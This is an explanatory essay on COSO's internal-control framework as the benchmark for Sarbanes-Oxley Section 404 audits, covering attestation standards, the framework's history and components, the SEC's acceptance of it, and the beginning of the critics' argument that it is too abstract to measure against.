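# COSO's Internal Control–Integrated Framework as criteria for control audits

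## What a control audit measures against, and who wrote the benchmark

*Internal Control–Integrated Framework* sets out what a sound system of internal control consists of. Internal control means, roughly, the checks an organisation builds into its own work, such as a second signature on large payments, a monthly comparison of the ledger with the bank statement, or a board committee that questions the finance director. A private American body, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), published the framework in 1992 and revised it in 2013. Five accounting and auditing associations sponsor COSO.

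The law requires managers of most American public companies to state each year whether their controls over financial reporting are effective, and nearly all of them use COSO's framework as the benchmark. Many larger companies must also have an auditor report on whether those controls are effective. Critics argue that the framework, which a private committee wrote, is too general for so much to depend on it. Anyone who wants an outside auditor to report on an AI developer's safety procedures will face the same difficulty, since that auditor also needs a benchmark.

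### The parts of an attestation

In an attestation engagement, an independent practitioner reports on whether a subject, or someone's claim about it, meets stated criteria. The general rules are in *AT Section 101*, a standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of American public companies. The PCAOB took the standard over in 2003 from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, the accountants' professional body.

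Every such engagement needs a responsible party, the people responsible for what is being examined. For a company's controls, that is management. Management normally makes a written claim about the controls, which the standard calls an assertion. It may not base that claim solely on the work of the practitioner, the certified public accountant who performs the engagement. The practitioner must be competent, independent and knowledgeable about the subject. Specialists can supply some of that knowledge if the practitioner understands enough to explain the work to them and evaluate their results.

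The subject matter can be almost anything, such as the square footage of a building, a break-even analysis, a firm's compliance with the law, or a system of internal control. It can concern a single day or a period. The criteria are the benchmarks the practitioner measures the subject matter against. The users, such as shareholders and lenders, are the people who read and rely on the result, and they need access to the criteria too. Publishing the criteria is the obvious way to provide it, though some criteria, like distance in feet, need no publishing because everybody understands them. If only a few parties have access to the criteria, or can be expected to understand them, the practitioner must restrict the report to those parties.

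The report comes last and states the practitioner's conclusion about the subject in relation to the criteria. In an examination, the practitioner gathers enough evidence for a high level of assurance and gives an opinion. A review is less demanding and offers moderate assurance. The practitioner mostly asks questions and analyses figures, then says only that nothing came to light to suggest a problem.

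An accountant hired to confirm that a furniture shop's customer service is effective cannot begin without a criterion for "effective." AT Section 101 gives a very similar example, in which one business might choose as its criterion that it resolves every complaint to the customer's satisfaction, while another might count repeat purchases in the three months after a first sale. If the shop refunds everyone who complains but hardly anyone comes back, its service is effective by the first criterion but not by the second, and two accountants could correctly reach opposite conclusions from the same facts. A reader who does not know which criterion was used therefore learns almost nothing from the report.

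The practitioner does not do the picking. That falls to the responsible party or the client, who has an obvious interest in choosing a flattering test. The standard therefore limits the choice. Paragraph 24 lists four attributes that criteria must have to count as suitable, and the shop will do to illustrate them:

- Objectivity: the criteria should be free from bias. A test that counts only the complaints the shop manager chose to write down is not.
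- Measurability: they should permit reasonably consistent measurements, in numbers or in words. Two assessors can agree on how many customers returned within three months, but probably not on whether customers "feel valued".
- Completeness: they should not leave out factors that would alter the conclusion. Complaints alone miss the customers who leave without a word.
- Relevance: they should bear on the subject. The size of the car park does not.

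Measurability is the attribute that causes trouble for COSO. Under AT Section 101, competent people using the same criterion should ordinarily arrive at "materially similar measurements". If criteria are too subjective or vague for that, the practitioner should refuse the engagement and may not offer a review instead of an examination. But practitioners will not always agree, according to the same paragraph, because these evaluations often require considerable judgement. Another paragraph allows for differences between subjects, since forecasts will produce a wider range of reasonable answers than the past return on an investment portfolio. The standard therefore requires reasonable consistency but does not quantify "reasonable", so careful readers can disagree about whether a given framework passes.

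A practitioner should ordinarily treat criteria as suitable if a group of experts wrote them and followed due process, which includes putting a draft out for public comment. This depends on how the experts produced the criteria and doesn't require testing whether several assessors who apply them reach the same answers. A practitioner can also use other criteria, including those the client wrote for itself, but has to check them against the four attributes.

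### What Section 404 requires

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act made control audits matter for American companies. Congress passed the act in July 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Under Section 404, codified at *15 USC 7262*, the annual report must include management's statement that it is responsible for adequate internal control over financial reporting, and its assessment of whether those controls were effective at the end of the fiscal year. The accounting firm that audits the company's financial statements must attest to that assessment as part of the same engagement.

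Section 404 has most of the parts of an attestation. Management is the responsible party, the accounting firm is the practitioner, and the controls are the subject. But Congress did not specify criteria for judging whether the controls were effective. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates public companies, addressed this omission in the rule that put Section 404 into practice, *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting and Certification of Disclosure* (2003). The rule requires management to base its evaluation on a suitable, recognised framework and to name that framework in its report. The SEC defined "suitable" using the four attributes in AT 101.

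The rule also defined internal control over financial reporting as the process meant to give reasonable assurance (a high level of confidence, though not certainty) that a company's published financial statements are reliable. The definition excludes how efficiently the company operates and whether it complies with laws, except those that bear directly on preparing the statements.

Management must state whether the controls are effective. The SEC ruled out the weaker statement that nothing had come to management's attention to suggest they were ineffective. Management must also evaluate how the controls are designed, test whether they work, and keep evidence of both. Asking staff whether a control works is generally not enough.

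If management identifies even one material weakness, it may not call the controls effective and must disclose the weakness. Under the definition the SEC adopted in 2003, a material weakness is a shortcoming in controls that leaves more than a relatively low risk that errors or fraud will materially misstate the accounts without employees catching it in good time. A company might well have one if the same clerk can add a supplier to the system and pay that supplier, nobody reviews the payments, and the sums are large enough. The definition sets how serious a shortcoming has to be but includes little about what a good system contains, so management still needs a framework to know where to look.

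Section 404's requirement for an auditor's attestation applies to fewer companies than the original text suggests. Congress and the SEC have since exempted the smallest companies, many newly listed ones and, from 2020, companies with low revenues. According to the SEC's May 2026 proposal, *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status*, companies in the "non-accelerated" class, which need no auditor's attestation, made up 51.9 percent of all companies filing reports in 2024. Together they accounted for 1.2 percent of the market's public float, the value of shares held by outside investors.

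The proposal would cut the auditor's role much further. Only companies with a public float of at least $2 billion for two consecutive years and at least five years of public reporting would still need the attestation. The SEC estimates that 19.2 percent of existing reporting companies would still need it, and that companies above the $2 billion line hold about 93.5 percent of total public float. The agency bases its case on cost, which weighs more heavily on smaller firms, but acknowledges that an auditor can find a material weakness that management missed or played down. Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, urged the agency not to adopt the plan in its current form, arguing that it would make going without an attestation the default for about 81 percent of the domestic companies in the agency's analysis. Management would still have to do its own yearly assessment.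 More companies would then assess themselves against COSO without an auditor's attestation, which would make the clarity of the criteria more important.

### Where COSO came from

COSO began as a response to fraud, well over a decade before Section 404. In 1985 five associations set up and paid for a commission to find out why companies published false accounts and what might make this less common. The five were the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, the American Accounting Association (whose field is teaching and research), the Financial Executives Institute, the Institute of Internal Auditors, and the National Association of Accountants, now the Institute of Management Accountants. The commission had six members and was independent of its sponsors. Most people call it the Treadway Commission, after its chairman, James C. Treadway Jr., a former SEC commissioner.

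The commission published its report in October 1987 under its formal name, the National Commission on Fraudulent Financial Reporting (1987). The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act had required American companies to keep accounting controls since 1977. Companies had to make sure, for example, that management authorised transactions and that somebody compared recorded assets with the assets on hand. Fraud continued even so. The commission studied 119 cases that the SEC had brought between 1981 and 1986 and found that managers had repeatedly overridden such controls. In other cases, the false figures came from managers' own estimates and judgements, which the accounting controls did not cover.

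Its answer was a broader idea of control that included the board's audit committee, the internal auditors, and what it called the control environment, meaning management's philosophy and operating style and how management delegates authority and treats staff. This fits the evidence about override, but it makes measurement harder. An auditor can establish whether someone reconciled the bank account in March, but two honest auditors may well disagree about whether the chief executive's operating style is sound.

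Several professional bodies had published their own accounts of internal control, so outside accountants, managers and internal auditors could disagree about whether the same system was adequate. The National Commission on Fraudulent Financial Reporting therefore asked its five sponsors to work together on "a common reference point" that would help companies judge whether their controls were effective.

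The commission also wanted the SEC to make managers report publicly on their controls, which the agency had proposed in 1979 and dropped in 1980 after heavy criticism. To reassure companies, the commission added that it was not suggesting that management "compare its controls to some exact standard". The two requests conflict, because a reference point is meant to settle arguments over whether controls are adequate, and a less exact one can settle fewer of them.

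The sponsors took up the request and became COSO. In a broadcast that COSO (2015) held with the SEC Historical Society for its thirtieth anniversary, people who had worked on the framework described the process. The committee asked accounting firms to bid for the job and chose Coopers & Lybrand, one of the large firms of the day. The firm expected to need about twelve months, but it started in August 1989 and finished in September 1992. Richard Steinberg, who led the firm's team, said that more than a thousand people contributed through interviews, questionnaires, workshops and field tests, and that the team found business executives held very different ideas of what internal control was. COSO's board could accept or reject the finished report, but Coopers & Lybrand made the final decisions about its content. An audit firm therefore wrote the benchmark for associations that included the auditors'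 own professional body and those of the finance executives and internal auditors whose work it would be used to judge.

The framework divides internal control into five components, from the control environment to monitoring. Larry Rittenberg, a later chairman of COSO, said in the same COSO broadcast that its effect in the 1990s was smaller than its makers had hoped. Auditors who had trained on debits and credits found it less structured than what they were used to. After Section 404 became law, companies suddenly needed criteria, and COSO's were the most comprehensive available.

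People now hold broadly three views on whether those criteria are adequate. One is that the COSO framework is suitable as it stands, which was the SEC's position when it accepted the framework in 2003. Critics say it is too abstract to measure against, so two competent assessors could examine the same company, reach opposite conclusions and both cite COSO in support. A third view is that a broad framework becomes testable once somebody adds enough detail by stating principles and listing characteristics to look for under each. COSO moved in that direction in its later work, in 2006 and again in 2013.

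## The 1992 framework: its definition, objectives and five components

COSO published *Internal Control–Integrated Framework* in four volumes in 1992. The main volume, *Framework*, defined internal control and set out its five components and the test of effectiveness. A short executive summary was written for chief executives, directors and legislators. *Reporting to External Parties* gave guidance to companies that published reports on their controls over financial statements, and *Evaluation Tools* provided optional assessment forms.

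### The definition, phrase by phrase

COSO defines internal control as a process, "effected by an entity's board of directors ...", intended to give reasonable assurance that the organisation achieves its objectives in operations, financial reporting and compliance with the law.

COSO used "process" to mean a series of actions that run through the ordinary work of a business. It wanted companies to build controls into that work instead of adding them on top, partly because separate procedures cost more. Some readers of the draft objected that control is a condition, not a process. COSO responded by defining internal control as a process and its effectiveness as the condition of that process at a point in time. An auditor who reports on a company's controls at 31 December reports on that condition.

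The definition mentions people because a policy manual has no effect until somebody follows it. Those people include directors but not outside auditors or regulators, so a company can't count its auditor's checks as part of its own controls.

Internal control can provide only "reasonable assurance" because people make mistakes and collude, managers can override controls, and controls cost money. COSO held that control has no meaning without objectives, but it left the choice of objectives to management and treated that choice as a precondition of internal control, so a company with a foolish strategy can still have effective controls.

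### Three kinds of objective

Operations objectives concern the efficient use of resources and include profit targets and the protection of assets. Financial reporting objectives concern the reliability of published financial statements, and compliance objectives concern following the laws and regulations that apply to the company.

COSO expected less of controls over operations than of controls over reporting and compliance. Outsiders set most of the standards in those two areas, and meeting them depends largely on what the company does, so its controls can give reasonable assurance that it meets them. Operations goals, such as a target market share, also depend on competitors and sometimes on the weather. For these goals, the most a board can expect from controls is to learn in good time how far the company is from meeting them.

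A company can have effective controls in one category and poor ones in another. COSO gives the example of a bank that keeps up-to-date credit files on its customers. Its lending officers ignore the files and extend credit by intuition. The finance staff, however, carefully review how much the bank should set aside for bad loans. The bank's controls over operations are weak, but an auditor who examined only its controls over financial reporting, as auditors now do under Section 404, could properly call those effective.

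A control's category can depend on the company's other procedures. A fence around a stockroom normally serves only operations, because a periodic count would reveal any theft and the accountants would record the loss. If the company relies on its running stock records instead of counting, the fence serves financial reporting too.

All five components apply to each category of objectives. COSO drew this as a three-dimensional grid, with objectives along one side, components along another and the company's units and activities along the third. An assessor can examine the whole grid or a single cell, such as the control environment for operations in one division.

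### The five components and a supplier's invoice

Suppose a bicycle manufacturer buys steel tubing from several suppliers, and its accounts department pays their invoices.

The control environment is the attitude to control among the people who run and work in the company. COSO calls it the foundation for the other components and lists seven factors: integrity and ethical values, competence, the board or its audit committee, management's philosophy and operating style, the organisational structure, the assignment of authority, and staff policies, from hiring to discipline. If the purchasing manager at the bicycle company earns a bonus only when costs stay under a quarterly ceiling, he has a reason to hold back invoices until the next quarter. An assessor would read the bonus plan and ask how the company treated the last person who broke the purchasing rules. She would also check how often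 the audit committee meets the internal auditors and whether its members ask difficult questions.

COSO gives the example of a defence contractor that had extensive policy manuals, many reconciliations and frequent government audits. Its senior managers did not want to know about wrongdoing, and the company eventually paid a significant fine for fraud at the Pentagon. The case supports COSO's view that good procedures are not enough, but it is less useful to an assessor who has to detect such an attitude before a scandal. COSO conceded that some items on its list for this component were "highly subjective".

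Risk assessment starts from the objectives. The bicycle company wants to pay only for goods it ordered and received, at the agreed price, and to record each cost in the right period. Its managers then ask what could go wrong, how much it would matter, how likely it is and what to do about it. Somebody could invent a supplier, a supplier could send the same invoice twice, or the company could record December's steel in January's accounts. COSO did not expect precise figures, since managers can often only call a risk large, moderate or small.

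COSO gave particular attention to change, listing eight circumstances that call for reassessing risk, including new staff, rapid growth, a new computer system and a restructuring. If the bicycle company replaced its purchasing software in October, an assessor would want evidence that somebody reconsidered the risks at the time, such as a revised list of risks or meeting minutes. In a small firm, a monthly conversation between the owner and the department heads might be enough.

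Control activities are the policies and procedures that help make sure people carry out management's response to those risks. They are probably what most people think of as internal control. The bicycle company's software compares each invoice with the purchase order and the warehouse's record of delivery, and holds back any invoice that doesn't match. Purchase orders carry serial numbers, so a missing or duplicate order shows up. The clerk who adds suppliers to the system cannot release payments. An assessor would look for the documents behind a sample of payments and use the access records to find out whether anyone could both add a supplier and pay it. She would also ask whether each control deals with a risk that matters, since staff can carry out a control correctly even when it serves no purpose.

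The matching software depends on other controls. COSO distinguishes application controls, such as comparing invoices, from general controls over the computer system, such as limits on who may alter a program. Every evening the software prints a list of mismatched invoices for a clerk to follow up. She can't tell from the list whether it is complete, so she can rely on it only if somebody tested the program properly and nobody has made unauthorised changes since.

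Matching also fails if the warehouse is slow to record deliveries. COSO deals with this under information and communication, which covers whether the right information reaches the right people in time and whether they understand their part in the system. It describes a company whose unit heads signed a form each month to confirm that they had reconciled figures. After serious problems came to light, it turned out that one thought he had finished once he knew the size of the difference between two figures, and another stopped after identifying the items that made up the difference. Neither had found and corrected the causes. An assessor who only collected the signed forms would have concluded that the control worked. An assessor at the bicycle company should therefore ask the clerk to explain what she does with a mismatched invoice. Staff also need a way to report problems to someone other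 than their own manager, for instance if a steel supplier offers the buyer a kickback.

Controls deteriorate as people leave, systems change and shortcuts become habits, and companies use monitoring to detect this. Ongoing monitoring is part of ordinary supervision, as when a manager questions a purchasing report that doesn't fit what she knows of the business. Separate evaluations are often done by internal auditors. COSO preferred ongoing monitoring because it usually catches problems sooner. If an internal auditor finds that the bicycle company paid an invoice twice, management should find out why the software accepted the invoice as well as recover the money, and the auditor should report the fault to at least one level above the person responsible. The cause may lie in another component, such as the control environment if a senior manager told staff to bypass the match for a favoured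 supplier.

COSO did not require companies to document every control. It accepted that an unwritten control could work well, and that an assessor could test it by talking to the people who perform it. But it advised companies that planned to make public statements about their controls to consider keeping supporting documents.

### How COSO judged effectiveness

After reviewing the five components, the assessor must decide whether all of them are "present and functioning effectively" for a given category of objectives. If they are, the company's controls in that category are effective. COSO calls this decision "a subjective judgment". In 2013 it kept the words "present and functioning" and applied them to seventeen principles as well.

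Several commenters on the draft thought it too strict to require every component, because strength in one could make up for weakness in another. COSO kept the requirement but allowed trade-offs. Controls in one component can serve a purpose normally served by another, and several partial controls can together be enough. If the bicycle company had only two accounts clerks and could not fully separate their duties, the owner could sign every cheque herself, and an assessor could accept that. But COSO's test has no scale for such trade-offs, so two assessors could agree on every fact about the company and still disagree about whether the owner's signature is enough.

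For financial reporting, COSO's glossary adds a more detailed criterion, the material weakness. Winters and Guy (1992), in *Internal Control*, doubted that this would work for every component, and asked what a material weakness in integrity or in management's operating style would consist of. Both were on the staff of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), and Winters had been a consultant on the COSO study. They reported, from experience at the AICPA and without a count of cases, that auditors almost never found a material weakness even in ordinary accounting controls, because people took it to mean that the company had broken the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act. They thought the criteria would probably improve, and compared them to accounting principles forty years earlier.

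### The 1991 draft and its critics

Before drafting, the Coopers & Lybrand team read about 700 publications and interviewed 45 people, only one of them an internal auditor. COSO released the exposure draft in March 1991, distributed more than 40,000 copies and received 211 letters. Chief financial officers and controllers wrote 107 of them, external auditors 23, and legislators and regulators 12. COSO's tally has no separate category for investors. COSO released a revised draft in February 1992 and received another 45 letters.

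The draft had nine components, and many readers found them repetitive. COSO moved integrity, ethical values and competence into the control environment, put managing change under risk assessment, and combined information systems with communication. It also dropped objective-setting as a component, which left five.

Regrouping the components could not settle some of the objections in the letters that COSO (1991) collected. Donald Perry, an accountant in California, pointed out that the Treadway Commission had asked for a common reference point, which he took to mean a definition that companies could use to assess their controls and report on them. He couldn't find one in the draft's 163 pages and long appendices. He thought integrity, competence, risk assessment and information systems were things to consider when evaluating controls, not parts of control, but COSO kept them all.

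Robert Rito, who ran internal audit at Kmart, accepted the nine components but disliked the emphasis on integrity and management philosophy as the foundation. He wrote that a company might argue that its excellent ethics made up for a failure to separate duties, and that most auditors had no training in judging ethics. The final text partly answers this objection, because a company still needs effective control activities however honest its managers are, but it doesn't explain how an auditor should judge their honesty.

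Readers also disagreed about how broad the definition should be. Some wanted COSO to cover only financial reporting, and feared that a wider definition would lead the public to expect controls to prevent business failures. P. J. Piccioni, the finance chief of Armco Steel, took the opposite view and suggested another term for "internal control", since people assumed that it concerned only finance. COSO kept the broad definition, arguing that it could accommodate narrower ones, and wrote the three categories into it so that readers could use just one.

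The evaluation tools began as an appendix to the draft. Gina Harney, an internal auditor at the electronics company Varian, expected to use them as a supplement, but she could not tell what O, F and C meant in the column headed "Category". The letters are the initials of the three kinds of objective. Rito thought his staff would find the checklist useful in future audits. Others worried that regulators would come to expect the COSO forms instead of the ones companies already used.

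In response, COSO moved the tools to a separate volume and described them as one technique among many, which companies could adapt or ignore. Still, the tools gave companies a printed model for a control matrix, a table that lists controls beside the objectives they serve. The set remained available in a two-volume edition, the AICPA's *Internal control, integrated framework* (1994).

### What the authors said it was for

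COSO said the framework was meant to provide a common definition of internal control and a standard against which organisations could "assess their control systems and determine how to improve them". Critics later argued that it was never intended as a pass-or-fail benchmark, and much of the text supports them. Before the study began, a task force had recommended directing the criteria towards management's needs. COSO suggested that a chief executive first discuss an initial self-assessment with the heads of the business units, then decide whether a deeper evaluation was necessary. Most chapters on the components end with a list of matters to consider, which COSO described as an incomplete starting point, not all of it relevant to every company. *Integrating concepts of internal control*, an article by members of the project's advisory council, introduced the draft as help for companies that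 wanted to evaluate and improve their controls.

A company can fail the framework's test of effectiveness, because COSO required it to satisfy all five components. COSO called the components criteria, which it defined as standards for measuring whether a system is effective. It hoped that legislators and regulators would agree on a common framework before they made rules about control reports, and it offered its own for the purpose. According to Winters and Guy, the agencies carrying out a 1991 banking law had indicated, before the final text appeared, that they would make COSO's framework the standard for the assessments the law required from managers and auditors.

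COSO had tried out the criteria and tools at five public companies, with annual sales ranging from under $10 million to billions. Each company considered all the components and examined at least one activity in detail. COSO describes these trials as a source of feedback and does not report having two teams assess the same company to see whether they agreed.

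## The SEC's case for accepting a private body's framework

COSO's framework was ten years old when Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, and until then most public companies had been free to ignore it. Section 404 of the act provided no criteria, so the SEC had to choose some. The SEC accepted COSO's framework only after commenters objected to the agency's first idea.

### A definition without a test

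In October 2002 the SEC proposed to define internal control by reference to AU 319, a section of the AICPA's auditing standards on how an auditor should consider a client's controls when planning a financial statement audit. The AICPA had added COSO's definition to AU 319 in 1995, so the proposal already relied on COSO indirectly. The SEC explained in its June 2003 release that it had thought AU 319 was the more formal and more widely accessible version of the definition.

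Of the twenty-five commenters who discussed the definition, eleven broadly accepted it and fourteen opposed it. Several opponents pointed out that AU 319 was guidance for auditors and gave managers no way to determine whether their controls were effective. The bicycle manufacturer's auditor could learn from it how weak purchasing controls should affect the number of invoices he checks. The finance director could learn that internal control is a process with five components, but she still would not know whether to write "effective" or "not effective" in the annual report. The American Bar Association's committees argued that companies could not carry out the new rules properly without criteria for making that decision.

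Five of the opponents asked the SEC to take its definition directly from COSO. Two of them had ties to the framework. The Institute of Internal Auditors sponsors COSO, and PricewaterhouseCoopers was formed in a 1998 merger that included Coopers & Lybrand, which wrote the framework. The bar association and the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, which made the same request, had no such ties. The criticism of AU 319 was correct regardless of these ties.

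The SEC had also asked whether it should set specific criteria for management's evaluation. Everyone who answered said yes, although the agency did not report how many responded. They wanted investors to be able to compare companies. If one company checks only that its ledger balances, while another also examines computer access and the audit committee's work, investors learn little when both call their controls effective.

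Some commenters wanted the SEC to require COSO's framework, or at least to acknowledge that it was suitable. Others preferred a general requirement that managers use suitable criteria from a group that had followed due process. The SEC wrote the general requirement into its rule and acknowledged in the accompanying explanation that COSO's framework was suitable.

### What the SEC decided about COSO

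The final rule requires management to use a "suitable, recognized control framework" established by a body that followed due process, including distributing the framework widely for public comment.

The SEC's rule for Section 404 requires criteria to have gone through due process, which AT Section 101 treats as only one way to qualify. Under AT Section 101, a furniture shop's manager could invent a test of good service and hope that an accountant found it suitable. A public company has to assess its financial controls against criteria that outsiders have had a chance to criticise. This is probably the best feature of the rule, since it takes away much of management's opportunity to pick a flattering benchmark.

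The SEC stated briefly that COSO's framework "satisfies our criteria" and that management may use it. This statement comes just before the list of the four attributes, but the SEC did not explain how COSO meets each one. Elsewhere in the release, it described COSO's "extensive study" and the adoption of COSO's definition in auditing standards. That history helps show that the framework was recognised, but it has little bearing on whether two competent assessors using it would reach similar conclusions.

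The SEC could have made a fuller case from facts available at the time. The framework is relevant to financial reporting because reliable reporting is one of its three categories of objective. The drafting process is evidence against bias, since COSO circulated two drafts and changed the text after hearing from companies, auditors and regulators, who had different interests in how demanding it should be.

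The framework's completeness is less straightforward, because the original 1992 text had a gap, or at least an ambiguity, about protecting assets. The General Accounting Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, and others complained that the management reports COSO envisaged did not deal adequately with the subject. COSO responded in 1994 with an addendum defining controls against the unauthorised acquisition, use or disposition of assets. The SEC copied that language into its own definition of internal control over financial reporting, because people might otherwise have disagreed about whether such controls were included. An assessor who left them out could have missed a weakness that would have changed her conclusion.

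Measurability has the weakest support. The SEC could point to AT 101's presumption in favour of criteria that experts write through due process. That presumption is sensible for an accountant who is taking on one client and can't realistically run an experiment first, but it is a weaker basis for a federal agency choosing a benchmark for thousands of companies. COSO's field trials could not supply the missing evidence, since COSO reported no comparison between assessors. Critics later concentrated on this point.

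The practical argument for COSO was much stronger. The SEC initially planned for larger companies to start reporting on fiscal years ending on or after 15 June 2004, about a year after it published the rule. Coopers & Lybrand had needed three years to write the original framework. Writing a new one would almost certainly have caused a long delay, and the result might not have been easier to apply.

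Accountants also had some experience with such reports, because a 1991 banking law required insured banks with at least $500 million in assets to assess their controls each year and have an independent accountant attest to the assessment. Winters and Guy had expected the banking agencies to make COSO the standard for those assessments. According to the SEC, however, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's regulations did not specifically require banks to name the framework they used, though the corporation believed that the attestation standards required disclosure.

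The SEC declined to require COSO. It noted that other countries had frameworks, naming a Canadian and a British one as suitable, and that Americans might write new ones. It also thought the choice would give small companies some flexibility. But the choice makes companies harder to compare, which commenters had wanted to be able to do, because "effective" may not mean the same thing under different frameworks. Since the SEC requires management to name its framework, readers at least know which criteria it used. A foreign company must still state whether its controls are effective, even if its home framework doesn't require that conclusion.

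### Why the auditor uses management's framework

*AS 2201*, the PCAOB's current standard for audits of internal control over financial reporting, states in paragraph 5 that the auditor should use the same framework as management. If they used different frameworks, their conclusions would be hard to compare. Suppose the bicycle company's managers find its controls effective under COSO, while the auditor finds them ineffective under a stricter framework. A shareholder could not tell whether the managers had missed something or the auditor had simply used stricter criteria. When both use COSO, they can disagree only about the facts or how to judge them.

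Sharing a framework with management doesn't oblige the auditor to accept management's conclusion. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule on Auditing Standard No. 2* (2004) contains the PCAOB's first standard for these audits, in which the auditor gives one opinion on management's assessment and another on the controls. If managers admitted a material weakness, an auditor could approve their assessment and issue an adverse opinion on the controls in the same report. The PCAOB later replaced that standard with AS 2201, under which the auditor's objective is to give an opinion on the controls themselves.

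The auditor decides which controls to test and reaches an independent conclusion, but management chooses the criteria. An auditor who thinks COSO is too lenient about some risk cannot substitute a stricter framework. The public depends on the SEC's conditions for an acceptable framework to prevent management from choosing lax criteria, so it matters how carefully someone has checked the framework against those conditions.

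### Is COSO the right body to hold the benchmark?

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act moved the job of setting auditing standards for public companies from the accounting profession to the PCAOB. A year later the SEC accepted control criteria from COSO, a committee that the AICPA helps to sponsor. Auditors have an interest in those criteria because broad ones can bring them more work and vague ones make it harder to prove that an auditor reached the wrong conclusion. The finance executives and internal auditors whose associations also sponsor COSO have their own interests, and none of the five sponsors represents shareholders or lenders.

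Auditors do not appear to have steered the SEC towards COSO's framework, although three of COSO's sponsors, the AICPA, the finance executives' association and the Institute of Internal Auditors, commented on the SEC's proposal. The SEC listed the AICPA among the commenters who accepted the proposed definition, which was based on AU 319, a standard written by the AICPA's own Auditing Standards Board. COSO also has to satisfy finance executives and academics, so moving to its framework probably left auditors with less control over the definition. The SEC's original choice therefore had a worse conflict of interest than COSO, though COSO's conflict is still a good reason to want outside scrutiny of it.

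Another complaint is about access. COSO holds the copyright in the framework and sells the full text, although the executive summary is free. A shareholder who reads that a company's controls are effective under COSO's criteria may have to pay to read them. AT 101 requires only that users have access to the criteria, and anyone may buy a copy. The price hardly matters to a pension fund, but it is odd to charge for a benchmark on which a public legal requirement depends.

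The most serious difficulty is that COSO decides when to change the text. The SEC made its 2003 finding about the 1992 framework. COSO published a new version in 2013 and said it would treat the old one as superseded after 15 December 2014. The SEC's rule names no framework, so the agency did not have to amend it or make a new finding before companies switched. Corporate Compliance Insights' *No More Time to Procrastinate in Implementing COSO's 2013 Framework* quotes a warning SEC staff gave at a September 2013 meeting, that companies still using the 1992 version would become more likely to face questions about whether it remained suitable. The warning gave companies a strong reason to switch by COSO's date.

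One defense of relying on COSO's framework is that the public can comment on it. COSO released a draft of the revised framework in September 2012, took comments until 16 November and promised to post them online in March 2013. Publishing the comments is a real check because it lets anyone see which objections COSO received, but it gives objectors little power. If a federal agency ignores a serious objection to a proposed rule, the objector can ask a court to set the rule aside. An objector to COSO's framework has no comparable remedy, even if everyone outside COSO agrees that part of the framework is impossible to measure. Investors also may not comment in large numbers, and COSO's tally of letters on its 1991 draft did not list them separately.

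Companies can in principle use another framework, but the PCAOB wrote its audit instructions around COSO. According to the standard in the SEC's 2004 notice, the directions to auditors "are based on the COSO framework", and any alternative should generally cover all of COSO's themes. AS 2201 still shows COSO's influence. Whatever framework management has chosen, the auditor must evaluate the control environment, including whether management's "philosophy and operating style" promote effective control. The quoted phrase comes from COSO's list of factors. A company whose framework omitted such matters would have trouble getting through its audit.

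The SEC's strongest defense is that it controls the legal rule. COSO can rewrite its principles, but it cannot change who must report or remove the ban on calling controls effective when a material weakness exists. The SEC has used this power to narrow COSO's broad definition to financial reporting and to add the language on assets. It could also stop accepting COSO's framework or publish criteria of its own, but it cannot easily correct one bad passage. Withdrawing its acceptance would leave nearly every company looking for another framework, so the threat to withdraw it becomes less believable as more companies rely on COSO.

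These safeguards make it reasonable for the SEC to let companies use a private text, but they do much less to establish that controls can be measured consistently against it. COSO relied on experts and public comment, and the SEC relied largely on the fact that COSO had done so. The PCAOB cites the SEC's rule and gives COSO as an example of a framework that meets it, and an auditor can then rely on the PCAOB. None of these bodies had to show that separate assessors using COSO reach similar conclusions.

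A private body also sets accounting rules in the United States, but Congress made much more detailed arrangements for it than for COSO. Section 108 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act sets conditions under which the SEC may recognise a private body's accounting standards as "generally accepted". These include a requirement that most of the body's trustees have no current or recent association with an audit firm. In April 2003 the SEC issued a policy statement finding that the Financial Accounting Standards Board and its parent foundation met the conditions (SEC, 2003). Public companies must pay fees that fund the board, and the SEC reviews those fees. The SEC's stated expectations of the board included public notice and comment, objective decisions and attention to costs and benefits. The SEC noted that it could still develop accounting principles itself or recognise other bodies. No statute governs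 COSO's trustees or funding, and the SEC accepted its framework in a single sentence less than two months after that policy statement. Nearly all companies use COSO, so the SEC could offer only a weak defence of this lighter treatment by arguing that they need not use it.

### The rule in December 2026

The framework requirement still stands. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, carries the 2003 wording on a suitable, recognised framework and public comment. The SEC's *Amendments to Rules Regarding Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2007) revised the same provision but kept the framework requirement. The SEC also issued guidance alongside the amendments to help managers concentrate their evaluations on the main risks. The PCAOB has approved changes to AS 2201 that take effect on 15 December 2026, but they do not change the paragraph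 on using management's framework.

The SEC's May 2026 proposal on company classes would exempt about 60 percent of the companies now subject to the attestation requirement, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *ICFR's Role in the Public Company Accountability Framework*, which cites the SEC's estimate. The center represents audit firms, which earn fees from these attestations.

Outside auditors would still examine controls to some extent at the exempt companies. The SEC pointed out that auditors of financial statements must still understand the controls that matter to the audit, and must tell management and the audit committee in writing about any material weakness they find. But they would not have to test whether those controls work in practice, and would publish no opinion on them unless the company chose to pay for one.

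Congress exempted companies outside the SEC's "accelerated" classes from attestation and left the agency to define those classes. Georgiev considers it "at best unclear" whether this allows the SEC to redraw them so that most public companies escape much of the regime Congress designed for them.

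## The critics' case: too abstract to measure against

By early 2005 the first companies had reported under Section 404, and many complained about the cost and the confusion. The finance executives' association had estimated the average cost at $4.36 million for companies with revenues of about $5 billion. The SEC asked for comments. Tim Leech, a consultant who trained companies to assess their controls, and Parveen Gupta, an accounting professor at Lehigh University, replied on 1 April. Leech and Gupta (2005) supported the law and thought it had already made company accounts more reliable, but they also thought the complaints were fair and put much of the blame on the criteria.

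### The argument and the evidence for it

The critics started from the SEC's rule that a suitable framework must permit "reasonably consistent" measurements of a company's controls. COSO's framework, they wrote, "was never designed to serve as a benchmark" for managers who have to assess their controls and report on them. They expected that similarly trained managers or auditors, given the same facts about a company, would not consistently reach the same conclusion, in which case the framework would fail the SEC's test.

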